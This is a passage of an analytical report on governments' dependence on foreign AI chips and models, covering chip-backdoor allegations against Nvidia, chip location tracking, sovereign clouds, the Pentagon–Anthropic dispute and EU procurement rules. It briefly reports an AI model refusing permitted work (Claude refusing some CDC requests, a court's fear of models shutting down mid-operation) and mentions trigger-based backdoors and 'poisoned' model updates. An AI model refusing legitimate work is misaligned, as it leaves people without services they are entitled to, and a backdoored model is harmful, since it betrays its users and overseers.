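| Hidden behaviour | Anthropic secretly weakened some answers, under a policy it had published; customers cannot inspect the weights | Political censorship; the company can change the service at any time | Political censorship, and worse code in one model; no proven back door; customers can inspect and retrain |

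## Why does China distrust American AI chips and services?

Leading American AI companies refuse to serve Chinese customers, and the US government limits which chips China can buy. Chinese officials also suspect that the chips China can still buy contain hidden tracking features or kill switches. They have published no technical evidence, but members of the US Congress have proposed tracking exported chips, and US authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments.

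### Services that Chinese companies cannot buy

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, but many developers there used them through its API anyway. In June 2024 the company warned that it would block this traffic from 9 July, giving little explanation beyond enforcing its existing list of supported countries. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered these developers free or cheap use of their own models. The Chinese government also keeps American models out by blocking ChatGPT and requiring companies to get approval before they offer such services to the public.

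In September 2025, Anthropic banned majority-Chinese-owned companies from using its services. Until then, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could open an account as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military work or to train rival models through distillation. Europeans similarly argue that the CLOUD Act can force American providers to share data.

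Neither company was acting on a public US order. The June 2026 order had little effect on Chinese companies because Anthropic's terms already excluded them. These bans give China a practical reason to build its own models but are not evidence of back doors. Suspicion of hidden functions is mainly about chips, which Chinese companies still want, keep for years and cannot fully inspect.

### The H20 summons

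To comply with US export controls, Nvidia designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, for China. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, then relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC said it was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It did not name the experts or publish a test. Even if the experts were right, that would not show that Nvidia had built the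 technology into the H20.

Official and expert comment in China was also cautious. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks" in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

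Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. In it, Nvidia compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and warned that hackers would find and use any such switch. The company offered no independent audit or design documents, so readers have to take its word. Nvidia had an obvious interest in being believed, but it also had a strong reason not to build a back door, because discovery of one would endanger its sales in every country.

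Neither side could easily prove its case. To show that a function does not exist, Nvidia would have to disclose the chip's design and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Chinese engineers had a simpler task, since they had worked with H20s since 2024 and needed to demonstrate only one back door. No such demonstration is publicly known, which counts against the allegation but does not disprove it. A function that responds only to a secret, digitally signed command could escape ordinary testing, like the signature-based back doors in AI models.

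The CAC may also have had commercial motives, since a security warning could steer buyers towards Huawei whether or not the regulator believed the H20 was unsafe. Lutnick and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly described the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks.

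The regulator had already acted against Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It opened a security review on 31 March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them. Nvidia faced only a summons, which is not a penalty under Chinese law. Fines for the violations under discussion are capped at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), so the damage to Nvidia's reputation with Chinese buyers mattered far more.

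In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report, which relied on two people with direct knowledge. The report is evidence that the US government was willing to track chips without telling the buyers. It does not support the claim that Nvidia built a back door into the H20, because a tracker hidden in a shipment is separate from the chip.

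### China's warnings and later restrictions

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips, smart devices and software might contain deliberate back doors. The ministry wrote that a manufacturer could use them to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect data in the background and send it back. It suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems, and that technicians check device logs and watch for unusual network traffic. The ministry named no company and described only what "might" happen.

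China then widened its restrictions on American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Two months later Reuters reported that the government had issued guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips.

The Chinese government did not block all American chips. In January 2026 it allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Officials probably would not have approved the purchase if they were certain that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch. More likely, they consider the risk tolerable for a commercial company that needs computing power now, but not for a ministry that handles secrets.

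*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to weaken China's drive to build its own AI technology. The risk of losing access to American chips is also a simpler explanation for that drive than back doors. Washington stopped H20 sales overnight by changing a licence rule, and could do the same with the H200.

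### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American proposal that most alarmed the CAC was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to catch smugglers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the true number, because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators uncovered.

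The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The bill's central rule, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary one year after the bill becomes law to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them.

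The mechanism can be outside the chip, despite its name. An earlier text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular inspections at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and location checks using signals sent to a trusted server. The Commerce Secretary could also approve other methods. Rehman sensibly objects that regular inspections would give smugglers time to move chips unless inspectors arrive unannounced.

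In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's location-tracking requirements for chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the CAC had grounds for calling the location technology mature, but his account does not support its other claim, about remote shutdown.

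### How signal delay reveals a location

A location check by signal delay works because no message can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. The signature proves that the reply came from that chip.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. At 200 km per millisecond, that puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip need time to process the message. Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

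Suppose the server is in Singapore. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would need almost 20 milliseconds to reply, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not there. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes much of southern China, but it could also be in Singapore on a slow connection. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.

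The method is harder to fool than satellite positioning because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that it is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to enforce export controls. The method's main weakness is that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it on an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

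CSET's researchers compared five kinds of checks and found only signal timing and physical inspections good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. They still recommend inspections as a supplement because timing has serious limits. One is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

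### Why locating a chip is different from disabling it

The timing check only measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server, so it cannot switch the chip off. That would take a separate function, which could work in two ways. The chip could shut down on command, but its owner could prevent this by blocking outside connections. Or the chip could stop unless it regularly received permission to keep running, in which case blocking the connection would disable it. Geofencing is a similar lock that stops or slows the chip outside an approved area.

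Some American politicians did want such a lock. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as to track them. The Next Web writes that some drafts of the Chip Security Act included a remote kill switch. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause only says that the bill does not require kill switches, so a company could still add one, or another law could require it. The fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause when it concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

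Critics worry about the code that a location check adds. The chip needs firmware that holds a secret key and responds to an outside server, and the manufacturer needs a way to fix that firmware. Anyone who can install a new version, including a hacker who has stolen the manufacturer's credentials, could add a shutdown function. The added risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since AI chips already run firmware that Nvidia writes and updates. A Chinese buyer who thinks Nvidia would install a hidden switch if the US government ordered it to has reason to worry about those updates even if Congress never passes the bill.

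The US government would also learn little from the check about a chip that Nvidia had lawfully sold to China, except that it was there. But the chip's Chinese owner would have to let a machine in a Chinese data centre answer regular signals from a server that American officials trust.

### Cutting off rented chips

Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them, and a US order could stop this without any special hardware. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would cover such rentals. A summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but it then went to a Senate committee and had not passed the Senate by early December.

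Congress may achieve part of the same aim through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators published the text on 8 December 2026, before either chamber had voted on it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would newly require companies to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in the article that it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, and ban exports of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In July, the Chinese government had already denounced the plan to add chip controls to the bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

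The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November already puts some of these rentals at risk. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies when the rule was issued must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. A data centre in Malaysia that cannot get a licence but wants more American chips therefore has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers.

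## How far can a customer protect itself while using a foreign model?

A customer can make its data much harder to reach and can keep working if service is cut off, but it cannot exempt the provider from the orders of the provider's own government. As Chavez points out, a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract. Each safeguard covers only part of the problem, and the most protective ones often come with older or weaker models.

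### Local hosting under local staff

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with a first site in the German state of Brandenburg. According to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, a company under German law runs it, all the operating staff work in the EU, and customers' data stays there. Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* adds that the cloud is physically and logically separate from AWS's other regions.

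This arrangement mainly slows a cut-off. An American manager who wanted to close a ministry's account would need the help of colleagues in Germany, who could take legal advice, warn the ministry or refuse. AWS has also said that the cloud can keep running without a connection to the rest of the world, and that its European staff have their own copy of the source code. But Amazon still owns the German company, which is why the EU's proposed assurance levels consider ownership as well as location. US export rules also apply to American technology abroad, whoever holds it. The local staff could perhaps keep the cloud running for weeks, but hardly for years without new software and chips.

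Local hosting limits compelled access only if the American parent company cannot reach the data. AWS promises "Zero Operator Access" for the system that runs its AI models, which means that operating staff can never see prompts or answers. This protects well against a curious or bribed employee but less well against a government order, because Amazon writes the software and could write a version that keeps copies. Local hosting does not protect against hidden behaviour in a model's weights, because the weights are the same wherever they are hosted.

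Microsoft makes similar commitments. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) describes an expansion on 20 October that includes oversight by European operators, customer-held keys, AI tools that run locally and the option to work disconnected. It warns that controlling daily operations does not make a customer independent of the supplier.

### Which models the sovereign offers include

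In May 2026 AWS announced that it would add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI to the European Sovereign Cloud. It named no Claude model among the additions. But two months later AWS added Claude Sonnet 5 to its separate cloud for the US government, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Release Radar* (2026).

European customers can get newer Claude models from AWS's ordinary EU data centres. The reseller EUrouter's listing, *AWS Bedrock*, includes Claude Opus 5.5, which is recent but weaker than Anthropic's Fable 5.2. However, AWS has its normal control over these data centres, and in June it revoked access to Fable 5 in every region at once. Customers should also check where their requests are processed, because AWS lets them keep processing in one region, spread it across an area such as the EU, or send it anywhere in the world for the greatest capacity.

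| Offer | Who runs it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A German subsidiary of Amazon | Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models among the 2026 additions; no Claude among them |
| AWS's ordinary EU regions | AWS | Recent closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer or a chosen partner | Gemini, in whichever version Google has prepared for offline use |
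| OpenAI for Germany | Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, using Microsoft technology | OpenAI's models; the buyer has to negotiate how soon new ones arrive |
| Mistral | Mistral, or the customer on its own machines | Mistral's newest, including Large 4 |

OpenAI and SAP announced their service for German public bodies in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026. It depends on two American companies, OpenAI for the model and Microsoft for the cloud software, so using a German operator removes only some of the points where a US order could take effect. Anthropic's most specialised government version, Claude Gov, is for US national security agencies. Another country's ministry would normally use Claude through Anthropic's own service or a cloud company.

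Mistral is French, so the US government has less direct power over it than over American providers. In August 2026 it introduced regional endpoints, which let customers choose where their requests run. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets a target of up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. For a ministry in Brazil, Mistral is still a foreign provider, subject to French and EU law.

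### Customer-held keys

Encryption protects stored data from compelled access if the customer alone holds the key. If the customer is a ministry, for example, the cloud company can lock each file with a separate key, then lock that key with a master key kept in a device on the ministry's premises. The company can then open a file only by sending a request to the device, and the ministry can record each request and refuse any it does not recognise. If a court orders the company to produce a file and the ministry refuses the request, the court gets only scrambled text, unless the company has kept a readable copy.

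That still leaves a gap in protection while a model processes the text. Chavez adds that encryption generally does not hide metadata, such as who sent a request and when.

Customer-held keys do not protect against a cut-off either. The provider can still block access to the scrambled files, so the ministry needs its own backup. It also has to guard the master key, because the files cannot be recovered without it.

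### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by processing data in an isolated part of the hardware. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to the server's memory, so the server's owner cannot simply read the prompts there.

The customer first has to know that the sealed area is real and contains the right software. The chip therefore calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for an approved version. It sends the prompt only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, and the answer comes back encrypted.

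This is the strongest available protection against compelled access to a hosted model. It can also help a little with hidden behaviour. If the fingerprint covers the model's weights, the ministry can tell when the provider has replaced the model, though it can't tell from the fingerprint whether the weights are harmless.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American, and the chip's resistance to tampering. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a cloud company has. Chavez thinks the technology is closing the gap for running models but is not yet a complete answer, especially for training large ones. The technology also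 can't prevent a cut-off, since the provider can still turn the machine off.

### Installed models and the Pentagon dispute

An air-gapped installation protects against both remote cut-offs and demands that the vendor hand over customer data. The best public evidence of what a vendor can do to an installed model comes from a dispute within the United States.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. Both sides had to explain how much control Anthropic kept over models already running on military systems.

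Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court in California that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

Anthropic replied that it had no such ability, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the evidence. After Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or see the prompts. The military version contains software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. The bans on certain uses exist only in the contract. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and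 the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

This account came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the case. But the Pentagon could examine its own systems and offered no evidence against the account. A week after his first statement, Michael filed another that discussed only the risk from new versions and no longer mentioned a shutdown. Government lawyers later wrote that the department feared a "poisoned" update and that real-time access was not its "true concern". Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found it undisputed that the company lacked back-door access to its installed models.

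The federal appeals court in Washington decided the case under the other law on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Anthropic had said that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. The majority held that this influence could count as a risk even if Anthropic's intentions were good.

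The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model can refuse a task because of its training, without any signal from the vendor. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

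On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree.

The two rulings conflict much more on the law than on the facts. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not reach an installed copy, and the appeals court's reasoning did not depend on a remote switch. A foreign ministry with the same kind of installation could therefore expect its copy to keep working after a cut-off, but it would still depend on the vendor for every new version. Testing each version helps, though Lin said that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected.

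The ministry would also be in a weaker position than the Pentagon. It might not get the same terms, and the US government could forbid Anthropic to send it the next version. The ministry should check that the software does not need a renewal code from the vendor, because an expired licence could stop even a disconnected system.

### Copies held by a third party

A provider can deposit a copy of its software with someone outside its home country, who releases it if the provider has to stop the service. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for its European partners to use in that event. The copy could keep a cloud platform running after a cut-off if the partners had the machines and enough engineers who understood the code.

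The promise is less useful for AI because source code does not include a model's weights, and Claude's weights belong to Anthropic, not Microsoft. No leading American developer is publicly known to have deposited the weights of its newest closed model with a foreign custodian.

Developers have good reasons to refuse to give a custodian their weights. A custodian who held Fable 5's weights would also hold those of Mythos 5, so anyone who stole the copy would get one of the most capable hacking tools in the world. US export rules can also restrict the transfer of American technology from one foreign country to another, so a Swiss custodian who released the weights after an American ban might break US law.

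A deposit of weights would mainly protect the customer against a cut-off. It would not protect against demands for data while the normal service was running. It could help inspectors look for hidden behaviour if the agreement let them examine the copy and confirm that it matched the model in use.

### A promise to sue

Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech*, objects that Microsoft's promise to challenge any suspension of its European cloud in court changes neither the code nor the ownership. The customer still has to trust that whoever really controls the company will not override that promise.

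Microsoft promised only to fight an order, and a provider has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show roughly how long that can take. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin suspended the measures before her 17 days later, on 26 March, but the appeals court refused an emergency pause on 8 April. If Anthropic had sued over the June export order on the day it arrived and won a suspension just as quickly, it would have regained its models only one day before the government withdrew the order.

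Contracts are more useful against decisions the provider makes on its own. A ministry can demand notice before any suspension, the right to export its data in a usable format, and help moving to another supplier. Such terms might have helped Nayara Energy, which Microsoft cut off without an American order.

### A second model kept ready

A fallback model limits the damage from a cut-off, but only if the same government order cannot block it too. Using two American services protects a ministry if one company goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but the US government could restrict both. An open-weight model run on the ministry's own machines, or on a local company's, is safer. The best choice depends on the model's security, censorship and licence as well as its quality.

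The ministry has to test its fallback before needing it. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, the US health department announced that it would disable the service. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work an agency should do before a cut-off. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, ten times as long as the June cut-off lasted.

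Tests should include sensitive subjects. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A health ministry that switched to an untested model during an epidemic could run into similar refusals.

### Eighteen days without the main model

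Suppose a health ministry uses a hosted American model to draft documents and to sort 2,000 reports a day of possible drug side effects, so that doctors see the urgent ones first. A US order then makes all the provider's models unavailable for 18 days. That order would be harsher than the June order, which left Opus 4.8 available. The figures are invented.

Without a fallback, the ministry's email, databases and hospital systems keep running if they do not use the model. Staff can write documents themselves, but more slowly. The main problem is sorting the 2,000 reports that arrive each day. If staff can sort 500 a day by hand, the backlog reaches 27,000 after 18 days. Once the model returns, it can process 5,000 reports a day, enough to handle new arrivals and clear the backlog in nine days. The disruption therefore lasts 27 days, and some urgent reports may wait unread for much of that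 time.

With a tested open-weight fallback, the ministry resumes sorting after one day, but at lower quality. The usual model passes 5 per cent of reports to a person because it can't sort them reliably, while the fallback passes on 10 per cent. Staff therefore have to check 100 more reports a day, or 1,700 over the remaining 17 days.

If the ministry's main model is an air-gapped copy, the order changes nothing during the 18 days. But the copy is older than the hosted model, which creates extra work for staff all year. If the copy passes on 8 per cent of reports, staff make 60 more checks a day than with the newest model, or 21,900 more a year.

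| | No fallback | Tested open-weight fallback | Air-gapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Three-quarters of reports wait | Stops for one day | Continues |
| Extra human checks | Up to 500 reports a day sorted by hand | 1,700 during the cut-off | 21,900 a year |
| Upkeep | None | Spare computing power; tests whenever either model changes | Chips, specialist staff and updates installed by hand |

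On these figures, the air-gapped copy would save the ministry checking only if there were more than about 13 such cut-offs a year. The risk of a short cut-off is therefore a weak reason to give up the newest hosted model, and a fallback is usually better. Secrecy is the stronger reason for an air-gapped copy. A ministry could reasonably use one for patients' records and pandemic plans, and a hosted model with a fallback for routine work.

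A longer cut-off would cause more problems under every arrangement. After two years without updates, an installed model would still answer questions but would know nothing about recent medicines unless staff supplied the documents. The software around it would have unpatched security flaws, which are a smaller risk on an isolated system but still a risk. Chips would also fail, and the ministry might need an American licence to replace them. With open weights, the ministry could retrain the model or switch to a newer one from another country, but with a locked closed-weight model it would have to wait until the US government let the vendor send an update.

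## What are governments doing about the dependence, and could it work?

Governments are trying three remedies: purchasing rules that favour suppliers under domestic control, national AI models, and guarantees from the US government. Each could reduce the risk, but none will end the dependence soon. The EU's purchasing rules are not yet law and would impose few requirements on AI models. Most national models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones. The US government's firmest promise, to the United Arab Emirates, covers only chips and is not legally binding.

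| Strategy | Cut-off | Compelled access | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU purchasing rules | Limit foreign control of cloud services; chips are exempt and models barely covered | Their strongest effect, at the levels that exclude foreign owners | Some checks on software, but no test of a model's weights |
| National models | Strong protection if they run on domestic machines | Strong protection on the same condition | Useful if the government can inspect the training data |
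| American guarantees | Could make cut-offs rarer, narrower and slower | Could give public bodies notice and a chance to object | No effect under the current proposals |

### The EU's four assurance levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a law to reduce reliance on foreign cloud companies. According to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

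The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for four "Union assurance levels" that the Act would create for cloud services sold to public bodies. Each level adds conditions to those of the level below it.

| Level | Main conditions | Who assesses the service | Can an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | The provider, subject to review by a national authority | Yes |
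| 2 | Staff work in the EU; measures prevent a foreign owner or government from reading data or disrupting the service | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Possibly, depending on how strictly auditors apply the conditions |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control of the provider | As for level 2 | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
| 4 | A higher security certificate; no foreign control over the software | As for level 2 | No |

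Level 1 already requires foreign-controlled providers to guarantee that their home country's law does not make them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers, because since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws within 48 hours.

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Member states would also have to identify activities that help preserve "public order", in sectors such as health, energy, defence and justice, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. A town library could keep its catalogue on a level 1 service, while a health ministry would probably need a higher level for patients' records. The Commission could overrule a member state's choice. It expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

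A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year drew no suitable bids, or if following the rules would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could become important for AI, because a ministry might argue that no recognised service offers a model as good as Fable 5.2.

### Could an American company pass level 2?

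Level 2 allows foreign ownership, but the provider must show that it has prevented its home government from reading customers' data, disrupting the service or forcing the provider to enforce foreign sanctions. No American-owned company could meet this condition if auditors took it literally, because a US order overrides the company's contracts and internal rules. The European Commission writes in the proposal that the special versions of their services that providers now sell do not solve the core problem of foreign laws.

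Much would therefore depend on the auditors. The provider chooses and pays its auditor, although the fee cannot depend on the result, and authorities in other member states can object to a national authority's approval. If auditors accept local staff and customer-held keys as sufficient, level 2 certificates will mostly go to arrangements like AWS's European cloud, which can slow a cut-off but not stop it. If they do not, public bodies will be unable to use American clouds for much of their sensitive work.

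At level 3, the Commission could admit providers from a foreign country that meets six conditions. One is that the country has no measures that make a provider disrupt its service or enforce sanctions, unless EU or national law would also allow this. The United States fails that condition today because its sanctions and export control laws are such measures. A promise from Amazon or Microsoft could not change this, since the condition concerns American law.

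### What the Act asks of AI models

The four levels apply to cloud services, which provide computing power, storage or software over a network. Chavez describes them as levels for "cloud and AI services", but the text has no separate levels for AI. A hosted model such as Fable 5 might count as a cloud service because customers use it over the internet on demand. In that case, its provider would have to meet the same conditions on location, data and ownership as any other cloud provider.

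Those conditions would reveal little about the model itself. From level 2 up, auditors must examine the source code of foreign software that matters for security, and the provider must have a plan to replace the software if a foreign government restricts it. But EU law defines software as computer code, and a file of weights does not obviously fit that definition. None of the levels requires anyone to search a model for triggers or test it for political bias.

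The Act contains two rules on AI for public bodies and their suppliers. A provider at level 2 or above may not let foreign-operated AI systems train on data generated through the use of its service. And when public bodies buy innovative AI systems, they must give bidders some credit for contributing to European technology. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and the credit must not decide who wins the contract.

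Suppose an American AI system earns 100 of the other 105 points and none of the 15 for European contribution, while a European rival earns 80 and all 15. The American system still wins, by 100 points to 95. The rule would help a European company that was already close, but it would not stop a ministry from choosing a much better American model.

The Act could even increase the use of foreign models. Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA* notes that the Act makes "AI first" a legal principle, encouraging organisations to consider AI whenever they look for a solution to a problem. If the best models remain American, a government that follows this principle could reduce its dependence on foreign clouds while relying more on foreign AI.

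### American chips in a European cloud

Chavez's main objection to the Act is that even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software and models, so the US government could still cut off access to them. He is right about chips. The annexes exclude hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia processors. But the annexes do cover software, and level 4 excludes software under a foreign company's effective control. Nvidia's chips need driver software that Nvidia writes, so the Commission would have to decide whether a level 4 provider may use it.

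A good reply to Chavez about chips is that losing supplies takes much longer to do harm than losing a service. If the US stopped selling chips to a French cloud company, the company could keep running its existing chips for years, although it could not expand. If the US ordered an American cloud company to close a French ministry's account, the ministry could lose its service the same day. European ownership removes the danger of that sudden loss and leaves time to deal with a cutoff of chips.

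The reply works less well for closed models. A European cloud company can host a Claude model only if Anthropic supplies it, and in June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its two most capable models to foreigners without a licence. To avoid this problem, a ministry on a level 4 cloud would have to run an open-weight or European model. The Act would give the ministry a safer place to run such a model but would not require it to use one.

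### Critics and timetable

American technology companies object that the rules go too far. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, complains in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that the Commission would exclude trusted providers because of where they are headquartered. The complaint is accurate about level 4 but overstated for level 1, which American companies can meet by setting up in Europe.

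Two other critics, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, expect the Act to preserve the status quo. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they argue that the Commission treats dependence as an information security problem, when governments want to use public purchasing to open the market to more providers. The Commission itself expects few services to need the top levels, which supports their view. If most offices need only level 1, most of their spending can stay with the companies that already dominate the market.

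The law firm Covington warns on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, and that member states may choose different levels for the same kind of work.

The Act had not become law by early December 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, listed it as legislation in progress. The European Parliament had a draft report. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*, telecoms companies welcomed its general direction but warned against imposing the requirements on private operators of critical services. The Commission's text makes risk self-assessment voluntary for these operators, but allows the Commission to make it compulsory later.

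Even after adoption, the effects would come slowly. Member states would have a year from the law's entry into force to finish their risk assessments, and public bodies would then have up to another year to change providers. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, a ministry might stay with its old provider until mid-2029.

### Models built at home

Many governments are also funding their own AI models or supporting a national company that builds them. The projects differ greatly in size and purpose.

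| Country | Developer and role of the state | A model it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a private company with strong political support | Large 4, a trillion weights, October 2026 |
| Switzerland | Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus, 70 billion weights, September 2025 |
| India | Sarvam, a start-up that the government's IndiaAI Mission selected and supplied with computing power | A model with 105 billion weights, February 2026 |
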